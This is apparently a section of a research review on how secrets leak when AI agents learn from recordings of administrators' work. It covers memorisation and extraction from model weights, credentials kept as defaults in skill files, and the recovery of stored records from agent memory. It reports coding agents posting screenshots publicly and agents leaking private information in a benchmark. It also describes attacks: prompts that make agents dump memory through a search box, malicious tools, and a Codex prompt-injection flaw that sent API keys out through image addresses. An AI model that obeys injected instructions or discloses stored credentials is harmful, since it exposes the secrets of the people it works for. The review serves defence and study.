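AI coding agents have also exposed images of their own work. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that these agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories. Glow found the screenshots, which exposed customer records and unreleased product features. The 343 affected firms included Fortune 500 companies. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the exposure PixelLeak.

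Agents took these screenshots themselves rather than recording human operators, so the case is not evidence that an agent learned a secret by watching someone. It is relevant because an agent's screenshots can contain the same material as a person's. An agent working in an administrator's account can open the same consoles and customer databases as the administrator.

After changing a web page, a coding agent may take a screenshot to check the layout or to show a reviewer that the change works. If it saves the image in the project folder and then uploads the project to a public repository, the image becomes public too. This can happen even if the agent understands the coding task, because it may treat the screenshot as part of the work and overlook who can see the repository.

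Images are also hard to check and remove. Tools that search code for leaked keys mostly scan text, so they can miss a key that appears only in an image. If a developer deletes a screenshot, the repository's history normally keeps it. A company can rewrite the history, but other people may already have copied the repository, so the company still has to replace any secret that the image showed.

The number of images is a poor guide to the harm. The total averages roughly 38 screenshots per firm, and many could be harmless pictures of buttons and menus, but one image of a customer database could cause more harm than all the others from the same company.

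### Microsoft Recall

People were concerned about stored screenshots before the current agents existed. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would take frequent screenshots so people could search their past activity. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon found that Recall kept the text from those images in a plain-text database, which malware running under the user's account could read without interpreting the images.

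Microsoft postponed the launch of Recall and redesigned it to be opt-in. The new version encrypted the stored data and required users to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, before viewing it. Microsoft also added a filter to keep passwords, payment card numbers and other sensitive details out of the screenshots.

Avram Piltch tested a preview of the redesigned Recall for Tom's Hardware in December 2024. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, but Recall still saved a card number he typed into Notepad and a US Social Security number in a loan application. A filter has fewer clues that a number is sensitive in a plain text window than on a payment page. Administrators do much of their work in plain text windows, so they would be unwise to rely on this kind of filter. Microsoft may have improved the filter since the test.

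Microsoft designed Recall as a personal search tool, not to teach agents. But its first version was exposed to malware, like the memory files of OpenAI's Computer History.

### Work files from contractors

AI developers also obtain examples of real work from people outside their companies. OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through its training-data partner Handshake AI, to upload files from past and current jobs. According to RTÉ, these include documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. A code repository, like a screen recording, can contain passwords and internal addresses.

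A contractor's upload can expose a company's data even if every later system works as intended. The company may not know that its files were uploaded, so it has no reason to change the passwords in them. Even a careful contractor may not recognise a forgotten test key in a repository with thousands of files.

A contractor who records her screen while using a current employer's systems could create a similar problem. A review before upload, like the one in *OpenCUA*, gives her a chance to catch a visible password, but her employer still has no say in whether the recording leaves the company.

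### Why access mistakes matter first

At Meta, a researcher put a copy of the data in the wrong place, and in the public repositories, coding agents posted images where strangers could see them. Both exposures came from ordinary access mistakes, and neither depended on a model having learned anything. A company that records its administrators therefore takes on this risk as soon as it saves the first file, even if it never trains an agent.

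Stored files are also more useful to an attacker than a model that may have memorised part of them. To get a password out of a model, an attacker has to find the right prompt and then work out whether the answer is real or invented.

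## Can secrets seen in training be recovered from a model's weights?

Secrets seen in training can sometimes be recovered from a model's weights. Researchers have trained models on API keys, email addresses and made-up codes, then recovered them. Their success depended heavily on how often a secret appeared in the training data and on whether the model could read it from the input instead of having to recall it. There appears to be no published test of an agent trained on recordings of real administrators, so any estimate of the risk in that setting has to draw on these experiments.

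### What counts as memorisation

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to text like its training examples. The weights do not hold a readable copy of that text, but sometimes they are adjusted enough that the model can reproduce a specific string from it, which is called memorisation. Recovering that string by querying the model is called extraction.

A common test for memorisation splits a training example in two and gives the model only the first part. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) counts a text as memorised if the model's output contains information from the missing part. In a recording of an administrator, the first part might be a database command up to `--password=`, and the missing part would include the password.

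A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, because it may have guessed. If the missing word is the username "admin", many models would get it right without training on the recording. A stricter measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares models trained with and without the example:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

The username "admin" would score close to zero, while a random 16-character password could score close to one because a model that had never seen it would have almost no chance of producing it.

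### The canary test

Developers can measure memorisation by planting a fake secret, called a canary, in the training data and checking how strongly the finished model favours it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version of this test.

Researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed "My social security number is 078-", the model supplied the remaining digits. It did so even though it was too small to store the whole dataset and they had stopped training before it began to overfit, so neither precaution is enough to prevent memorisation.

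The full test has four steps:

1. Write a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", and fill the blank at random.
2. Add the sentence to the training data, once or several times, and train the model.
3. Calculate how likely the model considers the planted number and every other number that could have filled the blank.
4. Sort the numbers from most to least likely and find the planted number's rank.

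The result is a score called exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 candidates. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. A code the model never saw would typically rank near the middle, which gives about 1 bit.

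Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. At 10 bits, an attacker who can rank the candidates will find the code within 1,000 guesses. A login page that locks after five attempts would still stop them, but they could make all 1,000 guesses against an encrypted file they had already copied.

Exposure has practical limits. Testers can't list every possible 16-character password, so they rank a long secret against a sample of decoys, and ranking first is then weaker evidence that the model memorized it. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide from customers. The test is therefore most useful to developers, who can run it before releasing a model, as Google did with its email-writing feature Smart Compose.

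Carlini and colleagues were concerned with secrets that are irrelevant to a model's task, such as a stranger's social security number in an email assistant's training data. But an administrator's password is relevant to the task of an agent that learns from the administrator's recorded actions, because it is the correct output whenever the recorded action is to type it.

### What earlier studies found

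Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduced more training text when they were larger, the text was repeated more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in model size, number of copies or prompt length added roughly the same amount of memorisation. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, also found more memorisation with longer prompts and, in most cases, larger models.

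The first large collections of extracted credentials came from code-completion tools. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) cites researchers who removed credentials from public source files and had the tools fill the gaps. They obtained 2,702 hard-coded credentials from GitHub Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. In another study the survey cites, about 8% of prompts designed to extract private information from Copilot succeeded.

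These totals may include credentials that don't work, because a code-completion tool can invent a key in the correct format, and a real key may have stopped working years ago.

### Secrets in fine-tuning data

To teach an agent its procedures, a company would normally fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times a secret has to appear in a fine-tuning dataset before an attacker can recover it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models with three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text that came just before a secret and checked whether the model produced the secret.

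The number of times a secret had to appear in training before a model could reproduce it varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the secrets that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88% at 10 copies, while Gemma 3 1B was near zero at 10 copies and reached 62% at 50. A company therefore can't test one model and assume that the same number of repetitions is safe for another.

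Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, tested whether API keys could be extracted, which are closer to what an administrator's recording contains. They collected 500 valid keys, 100 from each of five providers, and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short code samples containing them. Plain prompting recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 keys out of 100 from the three models. A more elaborate attack raised the averages to 35, 35 and 49. Both attacks used only the models' text output.

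These rates probably overstate what an outsider could achieve against a company's agent. The training sets were tiny, and the prompts were altered versions of code that the models had trained on. Also, only about 2% to 24% of the plausible-looking keys were real, depending on the provider. An attacker would have to test the keys to find the real ones, and the failed attempts could alert the provider.

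Zhao and colleagues also obtained keys from the deployed models Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test whether any of the keys still worked. Each key matched one already on GitHub, so a thief could have found it with an ordinary search. But a password from a private recording isn't on GitHub, so an outsider with access to the model might have no easier way to get it.

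### Typing a code that is not on the screen

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an interface recording. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 10,000 desktop examples. In most examples, the model had to locate a button or other control in a screenshot. In the rest, it had to type a reference code into a search field, and the correct response was an action such as `type("PRJ-TQW7-2KMP")`.

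In one version of the training data, the code was visible in the screenshot. In the other, the researchers had masked it, but the correct response still contained the code. After training, they showed each model the same screenshots with the codes masked and counted how many codes it typed correctly. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Times each code appeared in training | Recovered after training with the code masked | Recovered after training with the code visible |
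|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0–64% | 0% |
| 16 | 34–99% | 0% |
| 32 | 96–100% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 0% |

When the code was visible, the models learned to copy whatever code was on the screen. If the researchers replaced it with a different code, the models usually typed the new one and never typed the original. When the code was masked, the models had nothing to copy, so they could respond correctly only by associating the code with the rest of the screenshot.

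An ordinary password prompt hides the password on the screen, while the keystroke log records it. This protects the administrator from someone looking over her shoulder, but it may make a model trained on her keystrokes more likely to memorise the password.

The test gave the attacker a major advantage because it showed the models the original screenshots with only the codes masked. An outsider would rarely have a copy of an administrator's screen. But a company's login page looks much the same to everyone, so a colleague might be able to recreate enough of the original context to recover a code.

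A secret's exposure can also depend on the other secrets in the dataset. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median exposure of codes that appeared only once rose from 4.1 to 7.0 bits in one model. An administrator's recordings could have a similar mix, with a few passwords she types every day and many she types only once.

These results also show how a canary test could falsely reassure a developer. If the planted codes are visible in the training screenshots, the test may find no memorisation even though the same model has memorised passwords from masked fields. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place.

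### Why blurry screenshots can make memorisation worse

Lower-resolution screenshots may make secrets easier to recover from a model, even though the secrets are harder to read. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, found this effect in models that answer questions about scanned documents. They erased the answer from a training document, asked the original question again and checked whether the model still answered correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they discounted answers that a similar model not trained on those documents could also give.

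One model, Donut, memorised 63 of 4,654 test answers when trained at its highest resolution and 756 at its lowest. Pinto and colleagues attribute the difference to the model having to memorise answers it can't read in the image. Some of the answers they recovered were personal details that appeared only once in about 40,000 training examples, so removing repeated text would not have protected those details.

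An agent's developer could cause the model to memorise secrets by shrinking screenshots to save storage. Suppose an administrator reads a recovery code on one side of her screen and types it on the other. If the image is sharp, the model can learn to copy the code from it. If the image is too blurry to read but the recording still includes her keystrokes, the model has to memorise the code. Low resolution should help only when the secret in the image appears nowhere else in the training data.

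### Secrets that are present but hard to extract

Some secrets, such as an API key in an open configuration file, appear on screen but are never part of an action. Training doesn't require the model to produce them, although they can still affect the weights.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with images of invented people. They wrote a random number on each image and trained a model to name the person, a task for which the number was irrelevant. After 100 passes over the data, a statistical test could distinguish a person's number from one belonging to someone else in the training data, scoring about 70%, where guessing would score 50%. But the researchers could almost never get the model to state the numbers.

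In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) placed usernames on a model's training images. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity which usernames had appeared in training, but asking the model directly revealed none of them.

A fine-tuned model can leak text that appeared only in its training inputs. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records in which patients' names appeared only in the input. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, one small model produced correct names 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but it produced only 15 distinct names in both cases. In a larger model, the number of correct names fell from 83 to 48. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning consistently makes the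 leak worse.

Repetition was also a poor predictor in the hospital data, explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often a name came out. This seems to conflict with Noor and colleagues' results, but their models, unlike the hospital models, had to produce the secrets during training. Repetition probably matters most when the model has to predict the secret and can't copy it.

A trace of a secret in the weights is much less useful to an attacker than a password that the model will type out. Exposure scores do not reliably separate the two. Noor and colleagues tested how well a secret's exposure predicted whether the model would reproduce it, and the predictions scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A failed extraction doesn't prove that a secret is safe either, since another prompt or a better attack might recover it.

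### What this suggests about administrators' recordings

The secrets in the ten-minute database repair described earlier carry very different risks. The sudo password is probably the most exposed to memorisation, because a recorder logs the administrator's keystrokes even though the prompt doesn't display them. If she types it three times a day, a month of recordings could contain about 60 copies. In the OpenAI experiment, 32 copies were enough for almost complete recovery after a single training pass.

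Developers often make several passes over a small dataset, and each pass exposes the model to every password again. A company that fine-tunes an agent on a few hundred recordings from three administrators would repeat the same passwords many times among few other examples. This is riskier than training on a large public dataset such as *OpenCUA*, which has thousands of tasks from many people.

The payment API key carries less risk because it appears on screen but the administrator never types it. If the developer trains the model to predict only actions, the key is not part of any correct response. This does not protect the sudo password, because the administrator types it and the model is therefore trained to predict it.

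The risk from the written commentary that some developers add to each step is harder to judge, and no one has tested it directly. If the commentary repeats an internal address visible in the screenshot, the model can copy the address, so memorisation is less likely. If it mentions an address from an earlier screen that the model can no longer see, the risk is closer to that of a masked code.

When an operator pastes a password, it might stay out of the model's training target because the recorded action is only a paste shortcut. The password would enter the target if the developer's software replaced the shortcut with the pasted text to make the demonstration easier to learn from.

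### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, which removes repeated text from a dataset before training, takes few resources and is worth doing. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), it can reduce memorisation of pre-training data by up to ten times while also improving the model.

Deduplication works less well on demonstrations because the repeated password appears in recordings that otherwise differ. One might show a payroll repair and another a server update, so software that compares whole recordings would keep both. A developer could search for the repeated password itself, but after finding it, would have little reason to leave even one copy. Removing every copy of the secret before training is called redaction.

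### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each record would change the weights, reduces any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the combined result. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the data.

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For any set of possible models S:

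P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee by limiting how much the record can affect the probabilities. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and Noor and colleagues set it to 0.00001. When both are 0, the record has no effect on the probabilities. Larger values of ε allow it more influence.

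An attacker who has never seen a six-digit recovery code that appears in one record has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try. At ε = 5, the multiplier e^ε is about 148. Ignoring δ, access to the model can therefore raise that chance to at most 148 in a million, which is still good protection.

The guarantee weakens if the same code appears in several records, because the standard calculation multiplies ε by the number of copies. With two copies, the limit rises to about 2.2%. With three, it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) proved that this calculation overstates the effect of repeated copies on counterfactual memorisation, but they still weaken the protection.

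A developer can handle some of this repetition by treating all of one administrator's recordings as a single record. That requires more noise, because each person contributes more data. It also doesn't fully protect a shared root password, since five administrators who type it still count as five records.

Differential privacy also does less to protect secrets that are easy to guess, as Che shows. Suppose an attacker already has a 1% chance of guessing that a server is called `payroll-db-01`. At ε = 5, the guarantee limits the attacker's chance to 148 times that, which is above 100%, so it is almost useless. This makes access paths harder to protect with differential privacy than random passwords.

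The method can work better in practice than its guarantee suggests. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts, even when a secret appeared 50 times in the training data. But the models became much worse at their ordinary tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2's from 87% to 74%. A company is unlikely to accept such a large drop in accuracy in an agent that repairs its databases.

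Limiting the size of each change without adding noise preserves more accuracy but is an unreliable defense. It delayed the extraction of secrets from Llama, yet at 50 copies it increased the share recovered from Gemma 3 from 62% to 83%.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. One approach trains the model further to lower the probability it assigns to the words it should forget.

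Szep and colleagues compared unlearning with differential privacy and two other methods. They generally found a more consistent balance between privacy and performance with unlearning and with training the model to prefer responses that mask personal details. Unlearning even reduced leakage of names that the researchers had not used in the unlearning step. But the results depended on the size and quality of the sample of sensitive text that they gave the model to forget.

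Unlearning may also miss a secret that the model learned in a different form from the one used to unlearn it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to recognise people from images, then used written descriptions to try to make it forget their names. The model became worse at naming people from descriptions but could still name most of them from images. A company that used only text to unlearn a password might find that a screenshot of the login page still gets the model to reveal it.

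Unlearning is also difficult to verify. Common audits measure the probability the model assigns to the secret in a set of test contexts. Che showed that a model with more than a billion parameters could pass such audits and still reproduce a secret word for word when given one particular prompt. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a password has been removed from the model.

Pinto and colleagues had more success when they also trained the models on copies of the documents with the answers erased, teaching them to respond that the answer was not present. This reduced the number of memorised answers they could extract to zero in three models and to two in the fourth, and it also improved accuracy. A similar method might teach an agent to ask for a password when the screen doesn't show one, but it has not been tested on passwords in recordings.

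### Why a revoked secret is usually harmless

An administrator's password recovered from a model is useless if the server no longer accepts it. Training and releasing a model can take weeks or months, so six-digit login codes and most session tokens will expire before anyone can query the model. A company can make a long-lived password useless by changing it, without knowing whether the model memorised it.

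A password recovered from the model can sometimes still help an attacker after it has been changed. The administrator may have used the same password on another system, or followed a pattern that makes the next one easy to guess, such as changing `Spring2026!` to `Summer2026!`. An old encryption password can also still open backups made before the change, so the company would have to re-encrypt or delete every copy it can find.

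## How do secrets pass into an agent's skills and memory, and how do they get out?

Anyone who can open a skill or memory file can read any password in it. Whether a password ends up there depends mostly on the model that writes the file, because that model has to separate the reusable procedure from details that mattered only on the day of the recording.

### How Work2Skill writes a skill

Skill induction is the process of turning a recording into a skill file. In *Work2Skill*, an agent does this in five steps:

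1. It reads an authoring policy, which explains what a good skill contains, and a description of the recorded task.
2. It reads the log of actions and any key log, then looks at images from the beginning, the important steps and the end.
3. If the purpose of a click is unclear, it opens video frames from just before and after.
4. It writes the skill, returns to the recording if it notices a gap, and revises.
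5. It reads the finished file back and runs a final check, correcting any errors that the check reports.

The developers tested this on 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours of recording. Four models attempted the recorded tasks with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised the models' average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on 64 office and everyday tasks, and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on 286 general desktop tasks. The skills also helped when the developers changed details of the office tasks, such as a flight's destination and date.

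A skill written by one model can help another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored higher with skills written by GPT-5.5 than with its own. This is useful to a company that changes models, but it also means a password in a skill file can pass to agents other than the one that wrote it.

Under the authoring policy, the agent should replace names, dates, IDs and other values from the recording with general descriptions "when they are inputs rather than reusable constants". This rule is sensible for writing instructions, but it doesn't separate safe values from dangerous ones. For example, the agent should replace the date of a payroll run, which changes each time, but it may keep the address of the payroll server, which is a constant.

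Another part of the policy gives the agent a reason to keep an undocumented server address. The skill has to work without the recording, so the policy requires the agent to retain any detail whose removal could change which target it selects. That includes the address, since nobody could find the server without it.

A capable model would probably leave out an obvious password even without a specific rule. It would probably be less likely to recognize that an internal hostname is sensitive, or that a token is if it looks like an ordinary reference number.

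### Does anything check for leaked values?

The final check in *Work2Skill* confirms that the skill has a valid name, a description and some instructions, and that the agent read the task description and reread the file after last changing it. It also warns about fixed screen coordinates, local file paths and timestamps. *Work2Skill* doesn't describe any check for passwords, tokens or internal addresses, and its experiments measured how well the skills worked but not whether they revealed sensitive information.

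Such a test would be fairly easy to add. A developer could type a unique fake token during a demonstration, generate the skill and search the resulting file for the token. This is a simpler version of the canary test because the developer searches a text file instead of calculating probabilities from a model.

Some other systems do check for sensitive data. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes FedSkillGit, which removes private values on each user's computer and audits the result before adding a skill to a shared repository. FederatedSkill plants fake personal details and checks whether they survive into the summaries it shares. Zep Agent Skills scans draft skills for data specific to one case, and removes a skill from search if someone deletes the material it came from.

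FedSkillGit and FederatedSkill address skills that several people contribute to. According to the survey, they do not cover the library one person builds over time, which is what an administrator would create by recording her own work.

*When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) presents a benchmark for privacy leaks and impersonation using "persona skills", which imitate a particular person by summarising their knowledge, habits and way of communicating. The benchmark draws on conversations between a user and an assistant, so it does not measure how often a password on a screen ends up in a skill.

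### Recording a skill in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill both rely heavily on the user to keep secrets out.

| | Record & Replay | Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | Actions and window content | Screen, clicks, typing and voice |
| Stops | When the user stops it | When the user stops it, or after about ten minutes |
| Warning | Avoid secrets and sensitive data | Don't type passwords or secrets, or display sensitive information |
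| Review | The user can inspect and edit the skill | The user can read the proposed skill, then save or dismiss it |
| Keeps | The skill; the manual page gives no retention period for the recording | The skill and some screenshots, but not the video or audio |

The warnings are good advice for someone recording an expense claim, but they are harder for an administrator to follow when the task itself puts secrets on her screen. If she notices a secret while using Record a skill, she can discard the recording, but only before the time limit runs out. The app then sends Claude everything it has captured.

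Reviewing the draft is the best opportunity to catch a mistake. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, describes the result as an "inspectable, editable skill", which is an advantage over model weights. But users can easily skip the review. In Claude, they can click Save without expanding the proposal to read it.

An administrator who reads the draft will probably check whether it works, and a correct server address looks like a sign that it does. OpenAI suggests refining a skill to include "field defaults", which save users from entering the same value every time but could preserve an internal address.

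Claude may also propose an update to an existing skill if the new recording overlaps with it. An administrator who checked the skill carefully when she first saved it may pay less attention to a small change, even if the change adds a token.

*AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps more of the original recording. It replays a fixed sequence of recorded actions and stores small screenshots with the skill to find the same buttons again. A reviewer decides which typed text a future user can change. Normally, only text that resembles a message should be changeable, while search terms and other text that affects later steps should stay fixed. With this design, all 50 baseline runs succeeded. But if an administrator finds a server by typing its name into a search box, the rule for search terms would preserve that name word for word.

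### How a secret survives as a default value

Suppose the payroll administrator records herself restarting the export, this time through an internal web page that asks for an access token. She tells the agent that the pay period will change each month but doesn't mention the server or the token. The agent might write this invented skill file:

```text
name: restart-payroll-export
description: Restart the payroll export when it stalls.

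Inputs
- Pay period: ask the user.
- Server: use the one the user gives.
  Default: pay-jump-02.corp.example
- Access token: use the one the user gives.
  Default: EXAMPLE-7F3K-92QD

Steps
1. Open the export page on the server.
2. Sign in with the access token.
3. Restart the export for the chosen pay period.
4. Check that the status says "Complete".
```

The agent has partly followed the instruction to generalise. It has turned all three values into inputs, but has kept two of the original values as defaults because the skill would otherwise stop and ask for information that most users don't have. One demonstration can't show which values will change, so the agent can easily mistake a token that worked once for a permanent setting.

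This file would probably pass *Work2Skill*'s final check. It has a name, a description and clear steps, and it contains no coordinates, file paths or timestamps.

If the administrator shares the skill with the payroll team, each member gets the server's address and a working token. Their agents can use the token without anyone noticing it. Someone may copy the file to adapt it for another export, and the copy will keep both defaults. Deleting the token from the administrator's own version won't change the copies, so she has to revoke it on the server.

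### Credentials in published skills

Some published skills already leak credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found leaks in 520 (3.1%) of 17,022 skills sampled at random from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. The team searched the files for signs of credentials and ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and three researchers reviewed the results. Of the 520 skills, 437 leaked because the developer was careless, and the other 83 were malicious.

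The researchers found credentials written directly into 107 skills. One, a tool for collecting data from websites, had its developer's session cookie as the default value of a field. Anyone who ran the skill without supplying their own cookie would send the developer's. This skill resembles the hypothetical payroll skill, although nothing indicates that it came from a recording.

Published skills more often expose credentials that the user supplies than secrets embedded in the skills themselves. Snyk, a security company, scanned all 3,984 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, and flagged 283 (7.1%) for telling agents to handle secrets unsafely, such as by passing them through the model's context as plain text. Another Snyk analysis, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, found secrets embedded in only 0.7% of ClawHub's skills, close to the share in the SkillsMP sample (107 skills,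 or about 0.6%).

These percentages are a weak guide to skills made from administrators' recordings. The developers of public skills knew that strangers would read their files, and many wrote the code by hand. An administrator making a private skill may be less careful, and her recording may contain more secrets. But a model that writes a skill from a recording might remove credentials that a hurried developer would leave in.

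Most of the leaks caused by carelessness came from debugging code. Printing accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless developers' skills. Developers often have a program print a token during testing, then forget to remove that line. In ordinary software, the token might appear only in a terminal window, but an agent usually receives whatever the program prints as part of its context.

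A text search of the instructions alone would miss many leaks. In 76.3% of the affected skills, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had to consider the written instructions and the code together to see the problem. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass a credential to a script that sends it somewhere the instructions don't mention.

After the researchers reported the leaks, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into the files, but the researchers still found removed credentials in more than 50 independent copies. An administrator's team can likewise spread copies through shared folders and chat attachments that she doesn't control.

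### What agents save in memory

An agent can save a secret in memory without anyone making a skill. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes memory records that each pair a user's request with the agent's solution. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the k records with the most similar requests and uses them as examples. If its new solution works, the agent may add that to memory too.

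For an administrator, this creates a risk similar to that of the default value in a skill file. Suppose her agent tries an old database password, fails, and then succeeds with the current one. If the agent saves only successful solutions, the current password is more likely to enter its memory than the old one.

A request stored in memory can also reveal sensitive information, even if it contains no password. For example, "Restart the payroll export on pay-jump-02" includes the name of a server. If all of an agent's users share one memory, the agent may retrieve that record for anyone who asks about payroll.

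### Getting stored information out by asking

The simplest way to get information out of a skill or memory is to ask the agent. If a payroll clerk asks which server runs the export, an agent with the skill file in its context may answer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a Google Workspace skill that printed the user's login tokens. Once the tokens were in the agent's context, an attacker could ask the agent to reveal them. The researchers confirmed the leak in their sandbox, using malicious text hidden in other content instead of a direct question.

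Extracting a large part of an agent's memory takes more work, because each request retrieves only a few records. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested this on two agents running GPT-4o, each with 200 stored records. One answered questions about health records and retrieved four examples per request, and the other shopped online and retrieved three. The attacker could only send them ordinary requests.

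The attacker prompted each agent for the earlier examples and specified a way it could return them. The shopping agent couldn't write an answer directly, so the attacker asked it to enter the examples in the shop's search box. With 30 prompts, the attacker recovered 50 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

The small number of records retrieved protected the memory more than the model did. The 30 prompts retrieved only 55 different records from the health agent's memory and 27 from the shopping agent's, and the agents revealed nearly all of them. Without the instruction about how to return the examples, the shopping agent revealed only six records.

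A larger memory made it harder to extract everything. From the health agent, 30 prompts recovered 31 records when the memory held 50, but only 59 when it held 500. A large memory offers less protection against an attacker who knows what to look for. A clerk interested in the payroll server could ask about payroll, and the agent's search would bring up the relevant records. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may refuse more of these requests.

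The attack depends on several users sharing one memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 separate each user's memory, which stops one user from retrieving another's records in this way. However, *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) showed that separation doesn't protect against a malicious tool that the user has connected to the agent. Agents often include remembered details when they call a tool, and the malicious tool exploited this to collect more. In simulations, it recovered nearly half of the stored records when users triggered it 20 times, and most of them when there was no limit.

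An administrator's agent may be more exposed to this attack than most, because her work tends to involve many connected tools. Keeping memories separate also doesn't protect a secret in a skill file that she has deliberately shared.

A company could let people use a skill without letting them read it. This would make a token in the file harder to copy, but it wouldn't fully hide the procedure. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) tested whether someone could reconstruct a hidden skill by giving an agent carefully chosen tasks and comparing its visible steps with and without the skill. Agents using the reconstructed skills outperformed agents with no skill by 6.88 percentage points on average. An internal address would be particularly hard to hide, because the agent may have to open it where the user can see.

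### Injected instructions and the Codex image flaw

Prompt injection can also extract stored information. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex app for macOS shows how this could happen without the user doing anything further.

The app displayed web images when the model's response contained their addresses. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could hide instructions in a document or a connected tool's output. These instructions could make the model write an image address containing an API key. The app would then request the image automatically, sending the key to the attacker's server.

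OpenAI fixed this in version 26.527.31326 by stopping the app from loading such images. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, which is medium severity. There was no known attack using it when OpenAI published the details in July 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* (2026) lists it as an exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised party.

The flaw could expose any sensitive information available in the Codex session. Record & Replay creates skills for the same app, so the flaw could presumably have exposed a token in any skill the agent had loaded, even if the administrator never mentioned the token in that session or had forgotten that the skill contained it.

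OpenAI's fix is more dependable than instructing the model not to put secrets in image addresses, because the app no longer loads the image, regardless of what the model writes. But the fix only prevents leaks through image addresses. An agent that can send email or submit web forms could still leak secrets through those.

### Does it help to tell an agent not to disclose something?

Two experiments from 2026 tested how well agents keep information private when nobody is attacking them. Neither tested secrets learned from administrators, but both are relevant to a company considering adding "do not disclose credentials" to a skill file.

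*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a test called AgentCIBench. It gives an agent access to simulated applications, including messages, a calendar and a to-do list, and asks it to do something for a particular recipient. Each of the 117 scenarios contains some information the agent should share and some it should leave out.

The 15 agents leaked information in an average of 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked least often, in 13.7% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3%. Gemini was the best at including the information the recipient needed, so choosing the agent that completes the most tasks does not ensure that it will keep information private.

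In one scenario, the agent had to send someone called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. In a run through the applications' normal interface, Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all 12, including reminders about a vet and a dry cleaner. An administrator's list could also include "change the temporary password on pay-jump-02", although the test had no items of that kind.

The percentages overstate how often these agents would leak secrets in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios that made other agents leak. They describe the benchmark as a stress test. The comparison between agents is more informative than the average leak rate.

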